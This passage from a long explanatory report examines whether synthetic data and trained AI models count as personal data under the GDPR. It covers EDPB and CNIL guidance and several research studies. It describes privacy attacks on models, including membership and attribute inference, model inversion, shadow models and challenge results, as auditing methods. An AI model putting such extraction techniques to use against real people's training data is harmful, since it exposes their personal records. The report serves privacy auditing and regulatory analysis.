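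López and Elbi (2022) instead apply the identifiability test in *On the Legal Nature of Synthetic Data*. They conclude that synthetic data is pseudonymous or anonymous depending on how well the organisation synthesised it and what controls it applied afterwards. Evidence about the model can therefore be relevant, because the quality of the synthesis concerns the process as well as the resulting table. They considered the wider legal question unresolved because lawyers disagreed about how to interpret identifiability. The CJEU has since settled part of that disagreement in *EDPS v SRB*.

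*Synthetic health data, real regulatory challenge*, from the health policy organisation PHG Foundation, also relies on identifiability, but advises developers and users to treat synthetic health data as personal unless they can establish with confidence that the risk of identification is remote or negligible. It acknowledges that this caution may have drawbacks. In practice, the position is close to Ricciato's, except that Ricciato doubts whether anyone can establish that the risk is this low for a model they cannot interpret.

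*Privacy and Synthetic Datasets* (Bellovin, Dutta and Reitinger, 2019) found that some US privacy statutes overstate the risk that synthetic data leaks and so block useful sharing, while others understate it and permit risky sharing. The paper recommends combining synthetic data with differential privacy. Its analysis covers specific US laws on health and education records, so it does not show how the GDPR's broader definition of personal data should apply.

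In *Synthetic Data*, Gal and Lynskey (2023) raise a more basic doubt about the category of personal data. They argue that synthetic data upsets the balance that existing laws strike between privacy, the usefulness of data and other values, and they propose legal reforms. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they sort synthetic data into three categories by how far removed it is from real-world data. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, Gal and Lynskey dispute the claim that synthetic data is not personal data. They ask whether data with no link to anyone in the original dataset should still count as personal, and how the law should treat inferences drawn from data collected about other people.

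For example, an insurer could use general patterns in the hospital's synthetic table to set a higher premium for a new customer with a certain disorder, even if she has never been to this hospital. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, the insurer's inferences about her are personal data, but they do not make the table personal data. She could therefore have rights against the insurer under the GDPR but no claim against the hospital over the table.

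A study described in the University of Exeter's *Clear guidelines needed for synthetic data to ensure transparency, accountability and fairness* similarly warns that laws limited to personal data are poorly suited to regulating all types of synthetic data. Better tests of generative models would not solve this problem, because they measure what a model reveals about the people in the original dataset, and the insurer's customer is not one of those people.

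## How do European authorities assess whether an AI model is anonymous?

In December 2024, the EDPB set out a method for European authorities to assess whether a trained AI model is anonymous. National authorities had no common position at the time on whether trained models contain personal data. The method should cover the hospital's generative model, although it wasn't designed for synthetic data generators, because it applies to any model trained on personal data, and the EDPB mentions generative AI that creates new data as an example.

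### Hamburg's thesis that language models store no personal data

In July 2024, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) published a *Discussion Paper* on large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The authority concluded that these models do not store personal data.

The Hamburg authority's main argument starts from how a language model handles text. The model splits text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and converts them into numbers. During training, its parameters come to represent how tokens relate to one another. For example, the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns that "Mü" is followed by "ller" more often than by "he", which would make *Mühe* (German for "effort"). According to the authority, this is a fact about the German language, not about anyone called Mia Müller.

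The Hamburg authority contrasted tokens with information the CJEU had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or something that belongs to one. Tokens and the relationships between them do not, so in Hamburg's view they do not "relate to" anyone. If that is right, the means an attacker might use are irrelevant, because the information fails the first part of the legal definition of personal data.

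The HmbBfDI also responded to researchers who had made language models reproduce training data. It argued that some matches could be coincidences, and that an attacker can confirm a match only by comparing it with the original training data, which outsiders rarely have. Attacks also take expertise and time, and deliberately bypassing a developer's protections might be illegal in Germany. The HmbBfDI therefore thought that such attacks might be disproportionate or prohibited, and the CJEU excludes both kinds of means. It also objected that the researchers' estimate of $200 for one attack covered only the queries, not the expertise, the time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

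Under this thesis, a company could store a language model on its server without data protection law applying to the storage. People could demand to see or correct what a chatbot had written about them, but they would have no such rights over the model itself. Other organisations could lawfully use a model even if its developer had trained it unlawfully. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023 guidelines, which Hamburg cited. They compared an AI model to a statistical report, which results from processing personal data but contains none.

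### The EDPB's answer

On 4 September 2024, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion. It first asked whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. A yes would have confirmed Hamburg's conclusion and extended it to every kind of AI model. The EDPB answered on 17 December that such models do not always fall outside the definition, and that authorities have to decide case by case.

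A model is never anonymous if its developer specifically designed it to provide personal data about the people whose records trained it. The EDPB's examples are a model trained on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, and a model that answers questions about specific people with personal data from its training. A generator of synthetic patient records presumably does not belong in this group, because the hospital wants records that don't describe real people.

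For all other models, the EDPB asks what someone could obtain from the model. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer did not intend this, and information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. The EDPB adds that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model inferred it statistically. On this reading, a model that output a stay of 58 nights for the 34-year-old woman could still be disclosing her personal data, even though she stayed 61.

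A model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person whose data trained it:

- Someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface. This includes extraction that yields only probable facts.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

As with a dataset, protecting 7,999 patients is not enough if the model exposes one. Counting accidental disclosure also weakens Hamburg's argument about attacks, because a researcher who generates a synthetic table in the ordinary way and finds the woman's record in it has not bypassed any protection or spent disproportionate effort.

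The EDPB and Hamburg relied on the same CJEU standard but disagreed about whether a model's parameters can relate to a person and about how realistic the attacks are. Hamburg also set aside membership inference because it indicates only that a record was used in training, not that the model stores the record. The EDPB, however, counts membership among the things someone might realistically infer from a model. This difference matters for synthetic data because many of the strongest tests measure membership.

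Hamburg's argument about tokens would be hard to apply to the hospital's model, because a generator of tables can treat the woman's district as one category instead of breaking its name into fragments. It can then learn which ages, diagnoses and lengths of stay go with that district. In earlier experiments on census data, a single rare category in the synthetic output was enough to reveal that one person was in the original dataset.

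Anonymity also determines what happens after unlawful training. If the hospital trained its model without a legal basis but then anonymised it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. If the model still contained personal data, an organisation that adopted it would have to assess whether the hospital had trained it lawfully, for instance by checking where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. A developer that may have trained its model unlawfully therefore has a strong incentive to claim that the model is anonymous.

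### What became of the Hamburg thesis

The Hamburg authority appears to have dropped its thesis. The law scholar Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that the authority abandoned it on 22 May 2025, at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram content. She relies on two people who attended, one of whom was involved on the plaintiff's side. The official minutes record that the authority made a statement, but not what it said. Pesch is also a critic of the thesis, and argues in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025) that general-purpose language models are personal data because someone is likely to identify at least some of the people in their training data.

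She wrote this for a consultation by Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI. When the BfDI (2025) launched the consultation that July, it said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data. Two of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), summarised 30 responses in their slides, *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. More than half of the responses came from business. One sixth held that language models are always anonymous, which Bortnikov and Gosten note contradicts the EDPB's position. Another sixth held that they never are, and two thirds wanted a decision based on the risk in each case. The respondents were not a representative sample, but Hamburg's original view still had supporters half a year after the EDPB's opinion.

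### The evidence an authority examines

In its opinion for authorities, the EDPB listed what they might look for when a controller claims that a model is anonymous. The list is neither exhaustive nor binding, and no item on it is decisive by itself.

Because an authority should consider direct access and unintended disclosure, the hospital cannot judge its model's anonymity solely by what a planned interface allows.

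Much of the evidence concerns the hospital's choices before and during training. An authority would ask whether the hospital needed all the records and columns it used, whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data instead, and whether it filtered out irrelevant personal data. The authority would then look at the training method, including any use of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting individual records too closely. The EDPB describes effective privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy as a crucial factor. It also considers measures that change the model's output, but these protect only against queries and may do nothing against someone who has the model itself.

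The EDPB wants authorities to check that the developer built the model as planned, for example by reading audits and reports of code reviews. If the hospital planned to add noise during training but a programming error left it out, the design documents would describe a protection that the model lacked.

The authority should then examine how often, how widely and how well the hospital tested the model against attacks. Ideally, the hospital's documentation would cover:

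- any data protection impact assessment and advice from its data protection officer;
- the kinds of attacker it considered and the measures it took against them;
- the amount of training data compared with the number of parameters;
- who tested the model, when and how, and with what results;
- what it told users about the remaining risks.

If an authority reads the hospital's documentation and still cannot confirm that the hospital took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the hospital has failed in its duty as controller to demonstrate compliance. The authority does not have to extract a patient's record from the model first.

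### A passed test covers only the attack it used

The EDPB warns that passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. The attacks it names include membership and attribute inference, regurgitation (the model reproduces training data in its output), model inversion and reconstruction.

These attacks exploit different model behaviours. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026) introduces several of them. In attribute inference, an attacker might know someone's age, sex and postcode but not their income. The attacker submits the profile first with an income of €20,000, then €80,000, and sees which version gets the more confident prediction. In model inversion, an attacker might start with an image of random grey pixels and use a face recognition model to score how likely it is to show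 a Mr Dupont. The score might be 0.01%. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score, until a blurred but recognisable face appears.

A model can resist one of these attacks and be vulnerable to another. For example, a model that never copies the 34-year-old woman's record might still reveal that she was in the original dataset. An attack that fails might also succeed later with more queries, access to the model's parameters or a newly published technique.

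Failing a memorisation test is more informative than passing one. If a tester enters a few very specific requests and the model returns training data, this shows that the model memorises. If nothing comes back, the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) cautions that memorisation remains possible. Respondents to the German consultation also had doubts about tests. Bortnikov and Gosten sorted the answers on methods for estimating the risk of extraction. In 28% of these answers, respondents considered the methods to be weak evidence about anonymity, and in another 28% they said that no tool could identify every risk. In a third, they nevertheless considered the remaining risk extremely low.

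The legal standard covers every person in the original dataset and all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, but a hospital can only run particular attacks, often against particular people. Evidence about the model's design helps to fill this gap. For instance, properly implemented differential privacy limits what a model can reveal even under attacks that nobody has tried, which a record of failed attacks cannot show.

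### The CNIL's warning signs

The EDPB told authorities what to consider, but a developer also needs to know what to do first. The CNIL (2025) finalised recommendations on this on 22 July 2025 after a public consultation, and its English version is dated 5 January 2026. Whoever trains a model on personal data must always analyse whether the GDPR applies to it. Attack tests are necessary in most cases, and the CNIL lists warning signs that help a developer to decide. The hospital's generative model would show several:

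| Warning sign | The hospital's model |
|---|---|
| Identifying or precise training data | No names, but age, district and exact length of stay |
| Rare or unusual records | Yes, including the 34-year-old woman's |
| Duplicated records | Only if some patients appear more than once by mistake |
| Many parameters for the amount of data | Yes, if a million parameters learn from 48,000 values |
| Overfitting (the model follows its training data too closely) | Unknown until the hospital measures it |
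| No formal privacy guarantee in training | Yes, unless the hospital uses differential privacy |
| Further training of an existing model on personal data | Yes, if the hospital adapts a pre-trained model |
| A function that reproduces data similar to the training data | Yes, this is the model's purpose |
| Known attacks on similar models | Yes, researchers have attacked several generators of tables |

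Any generator that learns from personal records seems to show at least one of these signs, because it is built to produce data that resembles those records. Developers of synthetic data will therefore struggle to argue that they can skip attack tests.

A single sign of risk can be enough reason to test a model. For the CNIL, rare records are sufficient in the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. Some areas have few patients in the training data, so those patients stand out, and an attacker might use the model's predictions to work out whether one of them has cancer. In another example, a neural network learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If few of the households own a certain appliance, the network may give noticeably higher confidence scores for those whose data it was trained on, which would reveal who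 took part.

A model with none of these signs may still have memorised personal data. The CNIL says that their absence never rules out the need for a test, and calls for a more detailed analysis in such cases.

For most signs, the CNIL suggests a remedy, such as removing outliers and duplicates, using a smaller model or training with differential privacy. Some of these remedies can make the synthetic data less useful.

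### Attacks of rising difficulty

Because some attacks require a lot of skill and computing power, the CNIL recommends starting with easy ones. If an attack succeeds, the developer determines what type of personal data it extracted. The developer can then stop and assume that an attacker could extract every type of data in the training set just as easily, or continue with harder attacks and estimate the risk for each type separately.

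In the CNIL's example, a hospital wants a language model to help doctors write consultation reports. The hospital first trains the model on publicly accessible text, so that it learns to write, and then on pseudonymised medical reports. The warning signs indicate that the hospital should run attack tests, so it starts with simple queries. These extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the medical reports.

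The hospital could stop there. It would then have to assume that simple attacks would be highly likely to extract the patients' data too, and protect the model accordingly. If it continues, it may find that the medical reports are much harder to extract. The GDPR would apply to the model either way, because simple queries have already produced personal data. But the safeguards the hospital needs depend on whether an attacker can obtain confidential medical information or only material that was already public.

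To test its generative model, the hospital might first generate several thousand rows and search them for near copies of real patients' records, then request only rows similar to the 34-year-old woman's. For a harder test, it could train comparison models with and without her record, or examine the model's parameters.

It is much easier to show that a model is not anonymous than to show that it is, because one easy attack can be enough. To show that its model is anonymous, a hospital has to consider every attack that counts as a means reasonably likely to be used, and show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant. There is no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a hospital that finds a small but measurable leak would still have to judge whether it is insignificant and defend that judgement.

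### A restricted system around a model that is not anonymous

An AI system is a model together with other components, such as a user interface. The CNIL accepts that the GDPR may not apply to the use of a system, even when it applies to the model inside, if the system makes the likelihood of identifying people through its use insignificant.

For a system to count as anonymous, no user, even a malicious one, must be able to reach the model directly or reconstruct it by reasonable means. The provider can restrict access, modify outputs, encrypt the model and log how people use it, but restricting access does not automatically make the system anonymous. The provider must also run attack tests on the system in every case, whereas the CNIL requires them for a model alone only in most cases.

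For the hospital, this would mean letting researchers use its model only through an interface. The hospital might limit how many rows each researcher can draw and refuse requests for very small groups of patients. If attacks through the interface then failed, the researchers' use of the system might fall outside the GDPR. The hospital would still hold a model that contains personal data and would have to protect it. It also could not send researchers a copy of the model on the same terms, because they would then have direct access to it.

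This approach fits the idea from *EDPS v SRB* that data can be personal for one holder and not for another. But it depends heavily on the interface. Users may find ways around output filters, and the CNIL expects providers to account for such methods. The filtering experiments also showed that, with synthetic data, a filter can itself create a new leak.

The researchers cannot easily check this themselves. The CNIL therefore recommends that a provider who claims its system is outside the GDPR share or publish enough documentation for users to verify the claim. For models that are anonymous on their own, it describes sharing the analysis only as good practice.

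### If an "anonymous" model leaks later

A provider's conclusion that its model is anonymous can turn out to be wrong because the provider overlooked a weakness or because attacks improved. The CNIL recommends that providers regularly check their analysis against new research and give users a way to report incidents.

Suppose the hospital has declared its model anonymous and a researcher later extracts the 34-year-old woman's record. The hospital should stop anyone from exploiting the weakness and try to find out whether someone already has. It must consider whether this is a personal data breach. If it is, the hospital must document it, notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and inform the patients if the risk to them is high. Depending on how serious the incident is, the CNIL may require the hospital to retrain or delete the model.

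The CNIL says the hospital may not be liable if it carried out a sufficient, well-documented analysis, an unforeseeable advance made the extraction possible, and the hospital responded properly. A thorough analysis therefore has some legal value even if its conclusion turns out to be wrong. A hospital that had relied on a vendor's promise would be in a weaker position.

Repairing the model may be difficult. Pesch warns that removing some people's data from a language model can make the remaining data easier to extract. If something similar holds for models that generate tables, the hospital would have to repeat its tests after removing the woman's record, because the change might expose someone else. Retraining would also not affect synthetic tables that researchers had already downloaded.

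### PANAME, a shared tool for attack tests

Small organisations may struggle to carry out these tests. The CNIL found that research on attacks is scattered, that the available code often needs considerable work before a company can use it, and that there is no common framework for programming the tests. On 26 June 2025, it launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build a software library that is at least partly open source.

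The CNIL leads the project and handles the legal side. PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital platforms, does most of the development. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, contributes its knowledge of attacks on computer systems, and the privacy research project IPoP leads the scientific work.

In early 2026, the partners asked companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to try the library on their own models. The call gives two conflicting application deadlines, 28 March and 9 April. Participation was unpaid. The partners planned to start the tests with a workshop on 13 April and possibly hold a second round with a smaller group of testers.

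On the application form, the partners ask whether a model handles text, images, sound, video or tables, and whether its purpose is to predict, classify or generate, so a vendor of synthetic patient records could have applied. They also ask how the library could access the model and whether the applicant could supply "shadow models", which are comparison models that some attacks need. A small vendor might have to train many of these, which could be a serious obstacle.

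The tests can involve processing personal data. The CNIL treats the trial's tests as scientific research and presumes they are compatible with the purpose for which the participant trained the model. Participants still need a legal basis, must work in a secure environment and may not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

Under the provisional timetable, the library appears to be due for publication in autumn 2026. As of early December, the partners do not appear to have published the library or any test results, so it is too early to say how well the attacks work on generators of synthetic data, or how much expertise a hospital would need to run them. Even a good library would not settle whether a model is anonymous, because it would test the model only against the attacks it contains.

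### The criteria do not carry over automatically to synthetic tables

The CNIL says its criteria reflect the technical features of AI models and how developers build them, so organisations cannot automatically apply the criteria to anonymisation in other fields. It also says its advice on systems that restrict access does not carry over to other forms of anonymisation.

The hospital can use the method to assess its generative model, because the model was trained on personal data. It cannot assume that the same checklist works for a table it publishes. A table has no parameters to count or training algorithm to inspect, and once it is online the hospital cannot limit queries or log who uses it. In its letter on Anonymeter, the CNIL required a separate assessment of each synthetic dataset. Its guidance on models does not withdraw that requirement, and it leaves open whether finding a model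 anonymous is enough to treat its output as anonymous.

In December 2024, the EDPB told authorities to begin assessing a model with the most recent European guidance on anonymisation, which was still the 2014 opinion. That opinion tests datasets against three criteria, which are singling out, linkability and inference. Because models usually contain parameters rather than records that someone could isolate or link, the EDPB expected most of them to need the thorough evaluation that the 2014 opinion reserves for data that fails a criterion. The EDPB's July 2026 draft revises the three criteria.

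## How does a membership inference test work, and what has it found on synthetic data?

Membership inference is the attack researchers most often use to measure whether a generative model leaks. The attacker only has to work out whether the 34-year-old woman's record was in the original dataset, not what the record contained. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) note in *The Canary's Echo* that protection against membership inference implies protection against two more ambitious attacks, attribute inference and the reconstruction of records.

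### A guessing game about one record

To test a generator, researchers turn the attack into a game and play it many times. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, set out a version for released data. Applied to the hospital, it has a referee and a tester:

1. The tester chooses a target, such as the 34-year-old woman, and knows her full record.
2. The referee draws 7,999 other records from a larger pool of patients and tosses a coin. On heads, the referee adds the woman's record. On tails, the referee adds another patient's record instead.
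3. The referee trains a generative model on these 8,000 records and draws a synthetic table from it.
4. The tester receives the table and guesses how the coin landed.

In the version used by Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, the tester can query the trained model.

A tester who knows nothing wins half the time, so Stadler and colleagues measure the tester's advantage over guessing:

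Advantage = 2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1

Winning 50% of the games gives an advantage of 0, winning 75% gives 0.5, and winning every game gives 1.

General patterns among patients are the same whichever way the coin landed, so only a trace of the woman's own record can help someone guess the outcome.

### Comparison models show the tester what to expect

A synthetic table may contain 200 rows that resemble a certain 71-year-old man with a hip fracture simply because such patients are common, so the tester needs to know how many there would have been without his record in the training data.

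To find out, the tester trains comparison models, called shadow models, on similar patient records. The tester includes the target's record in the training data for some models and leaves it out for others, then draws synthetic tables from each model. *ReMIA* (2026) describes this method as the state of the art for attacks on synthetic data generators.

Suppose the tester counts the synthetic rows that resemble each target and gets these results:

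| | Woman, 34 | Man, 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Average count when the model trained on the target | 4 | 212 |
| Average count when it did not | 1 | 211 |
| Typical variation between tables (standard deviation) | 1 | 15 |
| Count in the hospital's table | 4 | 215 |

If the counts follow a bell curve, a count of 4 is about 90 times as likely if the woman's record was in the original dataset as if it was not. For the man, a count of 215 is only 1.02 times as likely. His count is much higher, but it gives almost no evidence of whether he was in the data.

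This number is a likelihood ratio. Carlini and colleagues calculate it from a model's error on the target record, because models usually make smaller errors on records they trained on. Stadler and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell the two groups of synthetic tables apart. They give it summary statistics (the frequency of each value or the correlations between columns), so the tester does not have to guess exactly what trace a record will leave.

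### A near-chance average can hide exposed patients

Most tests give each person a score, and the tester flags everyone above a cut-off as a member of the original dataset. The true positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. Lowering the cut-off increases both.

Plotting one rate against the other for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 means guessing. The AUC is convenient because it does not depend on one cut-off, but it includes cut-offs that no attacker would use, such as one that wrongly flags half of all non-members.

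Suppose the hospital trains its model on 4,000 patients, holds back another 4,000, and runs two tests on all 8,000. Test A identifies 40 of the members with certainty and is no better than chance for everyone else. Test B is better than chance by the same small amount for every patient.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses overall | 50.25% | 50.25% |
| AUC | Just over 0.50 | Just over 0.50 |
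| Members flagged when the test wrongly flags 4 non-members | About 44 | About 4 |
| Chance that a flagged patient is a member | About 92% | About 50% |

Someone who ran Test A with a strict cut-off could be fairly sure that 40 patients were in the training data, and the 34-year-old woman might be one of them. Test B could not place anyone there with confidence, yet both tests look harmless by either average.

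Carlini and colleagues made this argument with a similar pair of invented attacks. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, the cut-off in the third row of the table. They also showed that the problem arises in practice. A simple attack on an image classifier guessed correctly 60% of the time but found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It was good at recognising images the model had not trained on, which is of little use to someone trying to expose a member.

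### What the tester sees and must already know

A result also depends on the tester's access. The usual labels are confusing here, because several researchers call a test "black-box" when the tester sees only released data and cannot query the model. *Finding Connections* (2026), which introduces an attack on synthetic databases with several linked tables, divides tests on released data more finely. With its terms added, the options are:

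| Access | What the tester sees | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| No-box | One synthetic dataset | The target's record and the layout of the data |
| Calibrated no-box | One synthetic dataset | Also a set of similar real records |
| Shadow-box | One synthetic dataset | Also enough knowledge of the generator to train comparison models |
| Black-box | The model's responses to queries | Often similar real records, to train comparison models |
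| White-box | The model's parameters | Often comparison models as well |

*Finding Connections* argues that plain no-box access best matches how organisations release synthetic databases, because they usually publish neither the generator nor any reference data. But the hospital cannot stop an attacker from finding similar records elsewhere. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore tells data publishers to assume that attackers have such records.

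Their attack, DOMIAS, needs only the synthetic data and a reference dataset. It estimates how common records like the target's are in each, then divides:

Score = frequency in the synthetic data ÷ frequency in the real population

Suppose 4 of the hospital's 8,000 synthetic rows resemble the 34-year-old woman, but only 2 of 80,000 patients at other hospitals do. Such patients are 20 times as common in the synthetic data as at the other hospitals, so her score is 20, which suggests that the model fits her record too closely. If 2.5% of rows in both datasets resemble the 71-year-old man, his score is 1.

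Van Breugel and colleagues tested DOMIAS on synthetic versions of about 40,000 heart failure records. The attack was much more successful against a small, distinct group of patients who took a particular kind of blood pressure medicine than against patients in general. Most earlier attacks made this group look safer than average because they relied on finding dense clusters of synthetic records and so missed unusual people.

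In experiments on Californian housing data, attacks worked better when the generator had trained on fewer records or for longer, and when the attacker had more synthetic records. The last condition matters for a hospital that offers unlimited sampling. With large training sets, every attack fell to an AUC of almost 0.5. Van Breugel and colleagues call this reassuring overall, but warn that the average might hide confident attacks on a few people. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that models that generate patients' measurements over time preserve privacy.

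### The founding study found exposed outliers

Stadler and colleagues were the first to measure how much privacy people gain when an organisation publishes synthetic data instead of the original. They gave their tester one synthetic dataset, 10,000 reference records and knowledge of the training algorithm. This is shadow-box access in the terms above, although they call their attack black-box.

They tested three generators without formal privacy protection: IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN, which Yao and colleagues later used in their study of similarity metrics. Each training set contained 1,000 records from either the Adult census extract or Texas hospitals. For each source, they targeted five random records and five outliers, such as patients with unusually high charges or risk of death.

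The tester did little better than chance on the random targets but much better on outliers. Using simple summary statistics, it was right more than 60% of the time for four of the five Texas outliers, whichever generator had produced the data. For one of them, it was right almost every time when the data came from CTGAN.

It was hard to predict who would be exposed, even with IndHist, which ignores how columns relate. On the Adult data, the tester's success against the most exposed outlier was 68% with summary statistics. With correlations between columns, its best result rose to more than 84%, against a different outlier. Anyone who ran only the first test would have underestimated the risk and misidentified the most exposed person.

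These experiments show that some people are exposed, but ten hand-picked or random targets per source are too few to estimate how many. Models trained on only 1,000 records may also leak more than models trained on larger datasets. Yao and colleagues later ran an attack on everyone in one training set, which gives better evidence of how widespread the problem can be.

### Differential privacy worked only after repairs to the software

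Stadler and colleagues also tested two differentially private generators, PrivBay (a version of BayNet) and PATEGAN (a neural network). They set the privacy budget to 0.1, a strict value that should have limited the tester's advantage to about 0.11, or roughly 55% correct guesses. But for two of the five Texas outliers, the tester was right more than 95% of the time.

The mathematics was sound, but both programs implemented it incorrectly. They needed the range of each numerical column and the possible values of each category, and they read these directly from the original records without adding noise. Suppose the 34-year-old woman's 61 nights are the longest stay in the hospital's table and the next longest is 48. Software with this flaw would produce stays longer than 48 nights only if her record was included, so a synthetic stay of 55 nights would reveal that it was.

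Stadler and colleagues changed the programs so that the user supplies the ranges and categories from another source. The attack's success then stayed within its theoretical limit for most of the outliers. They could not fully explain the remaining cases, which might be due to other flaws in the software or similarities between the two sources of data.

The repair made the synthetic data less accurate. In the original Texas data, the average accommodation charge was between $9,000 and $11,000. In BayNet's synthetic data, with ranges taken from another year's records, it was between $218,000 and $232,000. Taking the ranges from the original records reduced BayNet's average error from about $215,000 to $9,000, so much of the inaccuracy came from the choice of ranges. But with the original ranges, the tester was right more than 80% of the time for three of the five outliers, even when the model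 used differential privacy. Better public information about plausible charges might have reduced the error without exposing anyone.

The researchers also compared synthetic data with an older method based on a procedure described by NHS England, which groups rare categories, caps extreme values and deletes some unusual rows. They used each version of the Texas data to train a program that predicts a patient's risk of death in five categories:

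| Training data | Accuracy with 1,000 records |
|---|---|
| Original records | 72.2% |
| NHS-style anonymisation | 70.5% |
| BayNet | 68.0% |
| PrivBay with a privacy budget of 10 | 62.0% |

With 5,000 records, PrivBay reached 68.4%, half a percentage point below BayNet, so differential privacy lowered the score much less when there was more data. Both were well below the original records, which reached 74.2%.

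The older method protected outliers whose rows it was likely to delete, but left the other three highly exposed to at least one attack. BayNet protected those three better. However, it made another outlier less safe. The tester could only guess about that outlier under the older method, but was right 69% of the time with BayNet's data. Differential privacy protected the outliers more reliably, but removed most of their influence on predictions for similar patients. Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offers no better compromise between privacy and usefulness than older methods, especially for studying unusual cases. If the hospital's synthetic table protects the 34-year-old woman well, it may therefore be of little use to researchers studying her disorder.

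### A competition to attack diffusion models

Since that study, many researchers have started using diffusion models to generate tables. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, organised to attack these models.

The organisers trained three kinds of diffusion model (TabDDPM, TabSyn and ClavaDDPM) on records from a Czech bank. They trained each model on a sample of 20,000 transactions, and ClavaDDPM also on linked tables about the bank's clients. For each model, contestants received a list of transactions, half of them from its training data, and scored how likely each one was to be a member of that data. To help them, the organisers supplied 30 comparison models of each kind with the correct answers. They ranked the attacks on 20 further models, for which they kept the answers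 secret.

The organisers received more than 700 submissions from 71 participants. The same team, Tartan Federer, won all four tracks with these true positive rates at a false positive rate of 10%:

| What contestants could see | One table | Several linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| The synthetic data and the model's parameters | 46% | 35% |
| The synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so both kinds of access revealed something about the training data, and access to the model revealed considerably more. In the bottom row, contestants could not query the models under attack but did have the comparison models, so their access was closest to shadow-box, although the organisers call it "black-box".

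A false positive rate of 10% is lenient by the standard of Carlini and colleagues. In the single-table tracks, about 82% of the transactions that the winning white-box attack flagged were members, compared with 71% for the attack that used only synthetic data. These shares are high partly because half of the listed transactions were members. An attacker searching a much larger population would raise many more false alarms. The rates also do not show how many clients an attacker could expose, because the targets were transactions and one client may have made hundreds of them.

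Most contestants attacked TabDDPM. The few who also attacked TabSyn, the other single-table model, had less success against it. Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether TabSyn is more private or merely less studied. The second explanation is plausible because attacks do not transfer easily between kinds of data. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) reports that existing attacks on image diffusion models were ineffective on tables, so the winning team had to develop a new one, which learns from the model's errors at different levels of noise. A hospital that had tested its model only with the older attacks could have concluded that the model was safe.

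One recent test found no leak. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.4984 for attacks on its main synthetic dataset, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Each round tested 299 members and 299 non-members, so a single false alarm meant a false positive rate of 0.3%. Such a test can rule out widespread leakage but could easily miss one or two exposed people. The paper says the result is not a formal privacy guarantee.

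### Synthetic text leaks less than the model that wrote it

A hospital might also want synthetic versions of doctors' notes. It could produce them by further training an existing language model on real notes. Meeus and colleagues tested this approach on film reviews and news articles, using the language model Mistral-7B. They used 1,000 artificial records, known as canaries, and gave each a 50% chance of being included in the training data. They repeated each included canary 12 times to make the effect of inclusion easier to measure.

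With access to the model's probabilities for each word, the tester reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.999. With only the synthetic text, the highest AUC was 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

The most successful attack on the synthetic text counted how often pairs of words occurred together. It worked better than searching for passages that resembled the canary, which suggests that the canary leaked through small changes in wording spread across the dataset. A person checking the text for copied passages would probably not notice these changes.

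Unusual canaries also differed from outliers in tables. The stranger a canary's wording, the better the model memorised it, but the less often it influenced ordinary output. For very strange canaries, the attack on the model worked best, while the attack on the synthetic text did no better than guessing. A hospital that tested its synthetic notes with such canaries could therefore get a falsely reassuring result. Canaries that began like ordinary text and ended strangely were often easier to detect.

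*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of synthetic text that was far more sensitive than the earlier method of counting word pairs. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron, with each canary repeated 10 times, and generated 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second language model on the synthetic emails and checked whether it assigned higher probability to the planted canaries than to similar ones they had left out. This second model picks up faint traces scattered across many emails.

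In some cases, the second model could complete the last ten tokens of a canary from the first fifty, although it had seen only synthetic emails. Attacks on the original model were still much more successful, so Mitchell and colleagues conclude that keeping it private gives significant protection. They generated the same number of emails each time, so their results do not show how quickly that protection would weaken if the hospital kept releasing more text.

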